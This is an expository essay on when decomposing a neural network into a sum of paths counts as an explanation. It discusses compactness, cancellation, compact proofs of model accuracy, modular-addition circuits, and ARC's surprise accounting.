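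Whether a sum of paths explains anything also depends on the question. Statistics about paths can explain a general property of a network, such as why it trains at great depth or why it tolerates the loss of a block, without explaining any particular prediction. De and Smith's account of why normalization favors short paths applies to a network with random weights, which is enough to explain why very deep networks start to train. But the account is the same whatever the network later learns to classify, so it cannot explain why a trained network classifies a particular picture as a dog.

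### Five conditions

To explain a prediction, or a kind of prediction, a sum over paths should meet five conditions:

- A few terms account for most of the result.
- Each of these terms has a description shorter than the matrices that produce it.
- Large terms do not merely cancel one another.
- The explanation also covers any quantities that one froze to make the sum exact.
- The terms stay the same when one describes the same function in another way.

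These are matters of degree, and a sum can meet some of them and fail others.

### Few terms with short descriptions

A sum of paths explains a network only if it has few terms and each term is short. Otherwise, the whole network could count as one long term, or a table with billions of entries could count as a sum of short terms, since each entry is only one number.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a transformer that comes close. It was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and it has one attention head, no MLP and 32 numbers in its residual stream at each position. On average, the 151 such models they trained gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

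They split each model into its direct path, its OV table and its QK table, and then separated the effects of the numbers from the effects of their positions. The direct path and the positional parts turned out to matter very little. That leaves two tables with 64 rows and 64 columns, and both have a short description:

- **QK:** the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. A list of 64 scores can therefore stand in for 4,096 entries.
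- **OV:** the head copies. Each number raises its own logit more than any other, except for some numbers below about 7. The exceptions matter only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

The one-layer language models of Elhage and colleagues also have few path terms, but the terms are enormous. The QK and OV tables of 12 heads and the table of the direct path have about 62.5 billion entries in total. They all come from roughly 79 million weights, so the expansion has about 800 times as many entries as the model has weights. "This head copies" is a useful summary of an OV table, but it leaves out which tokens the head attends to and which tokens are exceptions.

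In other networks, the sum needs too many terms. ResNet-34, for example, needs nearly all of its 65,535 interaction coefficients to reproduce its predictions.

### Terms that cancel

Suppose one network's output is 0.9 + 0.1 and another's is 50 − 49. Both sums are exact and equal 1, but only the first divides the output usefully. The path that contributes 0.9 supplies most of the result, and a 2% error in its term would change the total by only 0.018.

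In the other network, the two paths contribute 50 and −49, so removing either one leaves only the other's contribution. A 2% error in the 50 would change the total by 1, as much as the output itself. The absolute values of the terms add up to 99 times the output. To explain why the output is 1, we have to explain why the two terms nearly cancel.

Cancellation between paths can sometimes be explained. If a second path always contributes −0.98 times what the first does, the two add up to a single term, 0.02 times the first. The cancellation is then part of the mechanism, and stating the rule simplifies the sum. No one has given such a rule for ResNet-18, where leaving out one of the 255 coefficients changes most of the network's answers.

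### Frozen quantities

A sum with frozen attention patterns can miss the step that determined the prediction, as it missed the previous-token head in the induction-head example.

The explanation of the largest-number model does not have this gap, because it includes a rule for the scores. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by e^1.236, or about 3.4. If the largest number exceeds the other three by 5, it gets 99% of the attention. If it exceeds them by only 1, it gets 53%.

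We can use this rule to estimate where the model is most likely to fail. On average, a number raises its own logit by about 21.7 more than it raises any other number's logit. If the sequence contains one 40 and three 39s, the head therefore raises the logit of 40 above that of 39 by (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7, or about 1.5. The entries of the direct path have an average size of about 2.5, so they could in principle reverse this difference. The estimate uses averages, so it may be wrong for a particular model, but we could not have made it from a frozen sum.

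### Splitting a block

Consider a linear block that multiplies its input by 1.5. It has a direct path with a term of 1 and a path through the block with a term of 0.5. We can replace it with two blocks that multiply by 1.25 and 1.2, or by 3 and 0.5, without changing the function:

| Blocks | Path terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.25, then 1.2 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05 | 1.5 |
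| 3, then 0.5 | 1 + 2 − 0.5 − 1 | 1.5 |

The number of paths, their lengths and the amount of cancellation depend on how we divide the function into blocks. With 100 equal blocks, there would be about 10³⁰ paths, but the function would still multiply its input by 1.5.

Path terms are useful when the question is about the blocks themselves. Deleting the block from the single-block network removes a third of the output, while deleting one block from the two-block network, whose blocks multiply their input by 1.25 and 1.2, removes 20% or 17%. The path terms correctly reflect this difference in how well the networks tolerate deletions. But the number of paths cannot explain why both networks multiply their input by 1.5.

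Some path terms stay the same when the model is described differently. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. This changes the individual weights but not the token-to-token tables, because the rotations cancel when one multiplies the matrices. Expanding a path from input tokens to output tokens therefore gives a term that doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of basis for the residual stream.

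The division into heads can still be arbitrary. If two heads in a layer always have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices affects the model, and one could divide that sum between them in many ways.

### Are one-layer models fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues ask whether their one-layer language models are "fully understood" and conclude that it depends on what the phrase means. They say there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", because expanding a model into a sum of paths shows what every parameter does to the tokens. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression or knowing what it means to query a large database. But the resulting tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

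They also call the model a compressed Chinese room, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. Expanding the model turns the compressed rules into "a giant pile of cards".

A long list of paths may be the correct explanation, though one could object that it only restates the computation in a longer form. Much of what a language model predicts consists of separate facts. No general rule gives both "Obama" after "Barack" and the last part of "Knesset" after "Israel" and "K". If a network works by adding up many overlapping heuristics like these, there may be no short algorithm to find, and a researcher who insists on one may end up with a neat but false explanation.

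This reply is stronger for a table of a model's parts than for a list of its inputs and outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, use the term "null interpretation" for describing an MLP by evaluating it on every possible input. The tables of Elhage and colleagues are long compared with the weights, but they are much better than a list of everything the model does because they are far shorter. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible texts of three tokens alone, about 2,000 times the number of table entries, and the same tables also apply to longer texts.

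A longer description can also be easier to use. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, gives the example of Nicod's axiom, a single formula that can replace the usual axioms of propositional logic. It is shorter but far more opaque, and it makes ordinary reasoning harder to express. Similarly, a transformer's weights are compact, but hardly anyone could read a skip-trigram from them. Multiplying the weights out gives a longer description in which each entry has a meaning.

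So the expansion explains individual entries well but the whole model poorly. It also has more entries than it needs, because some are accidents, like the one that raises "utions" after "IN". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that compression amounts to understanding only if it captures stable regularities, not quirks of the training sample. The same standard seems reasonable for an explanation of a network, so a good list of heuristics should leave out the accidents and keep the entries that also help on new text.

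### Explaining a total instead of its terms

The total of a sum may be easy to describe even when it has too many terms to describe one by one. Yip and colleagues found a clear example in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The attention patterns are fixed, so most of the computation happens in an MLP with 512 neurons, each of which adds a term to the logits. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

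Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mostly responds to a wave of a single frequency, shifted by some angle φ. It then writes a wave to the logits that is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a scaling factor, adding up all the neurons with frequency k therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

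The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. The sum of the rectangles explains why the model answers 12, although any single rectangle explains almost nothing. This explains more than listing 512 terms, and it depends on a pattern that training produced, because random angles and weights would not approximate the integral.

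Totals by path length can help in a similar way. They let Elhage and colleagues dismiss 144 virtual heads without interpreting any of them. But a total can hide large terms that cancel. The integral is more convincing than most groupings because there is a reason to group its terms together.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

If an explanation captures how a model works, it should make some questions about the model easier to answer. Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They wrote programs that use a model's weights to compute a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The record of a program's calculations, together with an argument that the method is valid, is a proof of the bound. A program that needs fewer calculations gives a shorter proof.

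A program could always return 0% as a lower bound on accuracy, which is valid for any model but useless. It could also run the model on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof than this that still guarantees high accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

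Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 models that find the largest of four numbers. The table shows four of them, with averages over all the models and the number of operations rounded to a power of 2:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it checks every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The split into paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The split and patterns within the tables | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
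| The same, but with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The split into paths makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The split helps because the head's output is a weighted average over the tokens. Gross and colleagues prove that the model gets a sequence right if it gets right all the simpler sequences that contain only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. The program therefore has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. It can also calculate the path tables once and reuse them.

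This is good evidence that a path expansion can do more than restate a computation. The program still checks the contents of each path by brute force, so most of the reduction in computation comes from the structure of the sum. But structure alone is not enough, because the same program would run on an untrained model and could guarantee an accuracy no better than guessing.

### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

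The shortest proofs use more of the explanation, such as the rule that attention scores depend almost entirely on the number attended to. In the QK table, the pattern that follows this rule is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But the rest of the table is not zero, and a proof has to allow for the most harm it could do. At the same proof length, Gross and colleagues found higher guarantees for models whose tables followed the rule more closely. The guarantee therefore reflects how faithful the explanation is, though the relationship was fairly loose.

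Cancellation also weakens guarantees here. Suppose that two parts of a logit both depend on the last number in the sequence. For some last numbers the parts are 10 and −10, and for others both are 0, so the total is always 0. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −10, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. If it first moves the average effect of the last number from one part to the other, it can guarantee that the total is at least 0. Gross and colleagues used this trick. Without it, the guarantee in the table falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

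"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents small errors without any visible pattern as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Replacing the QK table with its main pattern causes only a small error. But simplifying each of the matrices that produce the table meant assuming that the separate errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The paper suggests that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up in practice.

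A weak guarantee therefore does not refute an explanation. The explanation may be correct and leave out only small effects that take a lot of computation to rule out. Similarly, "the head copies" is a good description of what the OV table does, but Gross and colleagues found no way to use that description to shorten the proof. They still had to multiply out the matrices, partly, they think, because they did not understand how the weights produce the copying.

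### Proofs for other models

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to choose between competing explanations of small networks that learn to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Two earlier papers had explained this kind of network in different ways. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which includes structure that both papers had missed, and turned all three into proofs.

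Their own explanation led to a proof that runs three times faster than checking every input and guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Comparing the guarantees that explanations lead to is a better way to settle such a dispute than judging which explanation sounds more plausible. Still, a factor of three is a modest saving, and the guaranteed accuracy was below 95% for more than half of the networks.

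Proofs are much harder to build for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a network that describes many layers of a model with one shared set of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately and counts their interactions as error. This error is too large to give a useful guarantee for a whole model, but the bounds are somewhat informative for single MLP layers.

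The paper also trains crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. Without the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the performance that the crosscoder recovers for a layer in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With the penalty, this rose to 63%. The result suggests that researchers can sometimes choose a decomposition whose terms interact less. But the penalty changes the description of the model, not the model itself, and stronger penalties made the crosscoder less accurate.

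Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply formal verification to the sparse substitutes themselves. For a range of inputs that includes synonyms of the original words, they calculate a limit on how far a transcoder's output can be from that of the MLP it replaces. In GPT-2, the gap grows so large in later layers that they doubt the features can still support meaningful interpretations. Like the crosscoder proofs, their method works layer by layer and does not yet scale to a whole model.

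### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks that proofs are too strict a standard for large networks. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, even if there is no reason to expect one. Proving that no pattern exists is often very hard. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it.

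ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume there is no further structure until someone points it out, so their conclusions can be revised. For the largest-number model, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from proofs were.

To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds two quantities, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

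The first measures the choices and coincidences that the explanation itself requires. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be given only the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, and an OR gate combines the two results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. As one notices more of its structure, the total changes as follows:

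| What the explanation includes | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit per output. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR gate reduces the surprise to about 0.415 bits per output. The complete explanation is that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

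The complete explanation needs the pattern of NOT gates, even though the pattern seems almost useless by itself because it takes 15 bits to describe and saves just over 15. A partial explanation of a network could likewise score badly because an important piece is still missing.

This method gives a plausible account of when a sum of paths explains a network and when it only restates the computation. Rewriting a network as a sum of paths adds no surprise, because the rewriting works for any weights, but it also removes none. The total surprise falls only when someone finds a pattern in the terms. The method also measures how surprising an unexplained cancellation is. In the sum 50 − 49, suppose that the second term could equally well have been anything from −50 to 50. The chance that the sum would land within 1 of its actual value is then about 1 in 50, which is a surprise of 5.6 bits. A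 rule that links the two terms would remove this surprise, but stating the rule would add some back.

ARC also applies the method to lookup tables. If a network has memorized facts, an explanation based on how it generalizes may have lower total surprise than a table. If no explanation does, the table is good enough. This supports the defense of the pile of cards, but only when people have looked hard for a shorter explanation of the model.

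Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which favors the explanation that gives the shortest combined description of a model and its data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes shorter descriptions an explicit goal for interpretability. But the choice of what to describe matters, because the shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs, "always TRUE", does not explain why this particular arrangement of gates produces them.

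The number of bits depends on what one assumes before looking. ARC's example treats the gates as random choices, which is easy to justify because ARC built the circuit that way. It is less clear what to assume about the weights of a trained language model. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by training an explanation's parameters to minimize total surprise, probably alongside the model.

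ARC has also developed a more practical standard. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its research, describes the conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. An explanation would then meet the standard if its estimates were as good as those from running the network many times.

### Explanation without compression

All these measures score shorter explanations higher, but an explanation may not need to be short. If a lamp goes out because someone cut a cable, the cut explains why, even if we have no compact theory of the building's wiring. Similarly, if changing what flows along one path turns a model's answer from "Mary" to "John", while changing other paths has no effect, we know what this answer depended on. On this view, an intervention can explain a prediction even if the path's matrices have no short description.

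This seems right for single predictions. A path patching result supports a claim about what would have happened if the path had carried something else, which an exact sum with frozen parts often cannot do. Path patching is also useful because someone trying to correct one error may only need to know where to intervene.

ARC's circuit shows what such a result can leave out. For any input, exactly one of the circuit's two halves outputs TRUE. If we force that half to output FALSE, the final output becomes FALSE, so the intervention correctly identifies which half was responsible. We could repeat this for all 256 inputs and get 256 correct explanations without learning why exactly one half outputs TRUE every time. To explain that, we need to notice that the halves are opposites, a fact that also makes the description short.

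A tested path explains a particular output without compressing the computation, but explaining a regularity takes a description that covers many cases. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names does some of both. It combines tested paths with a short rule to avoid repeated names, and that rule also predicted new errors.
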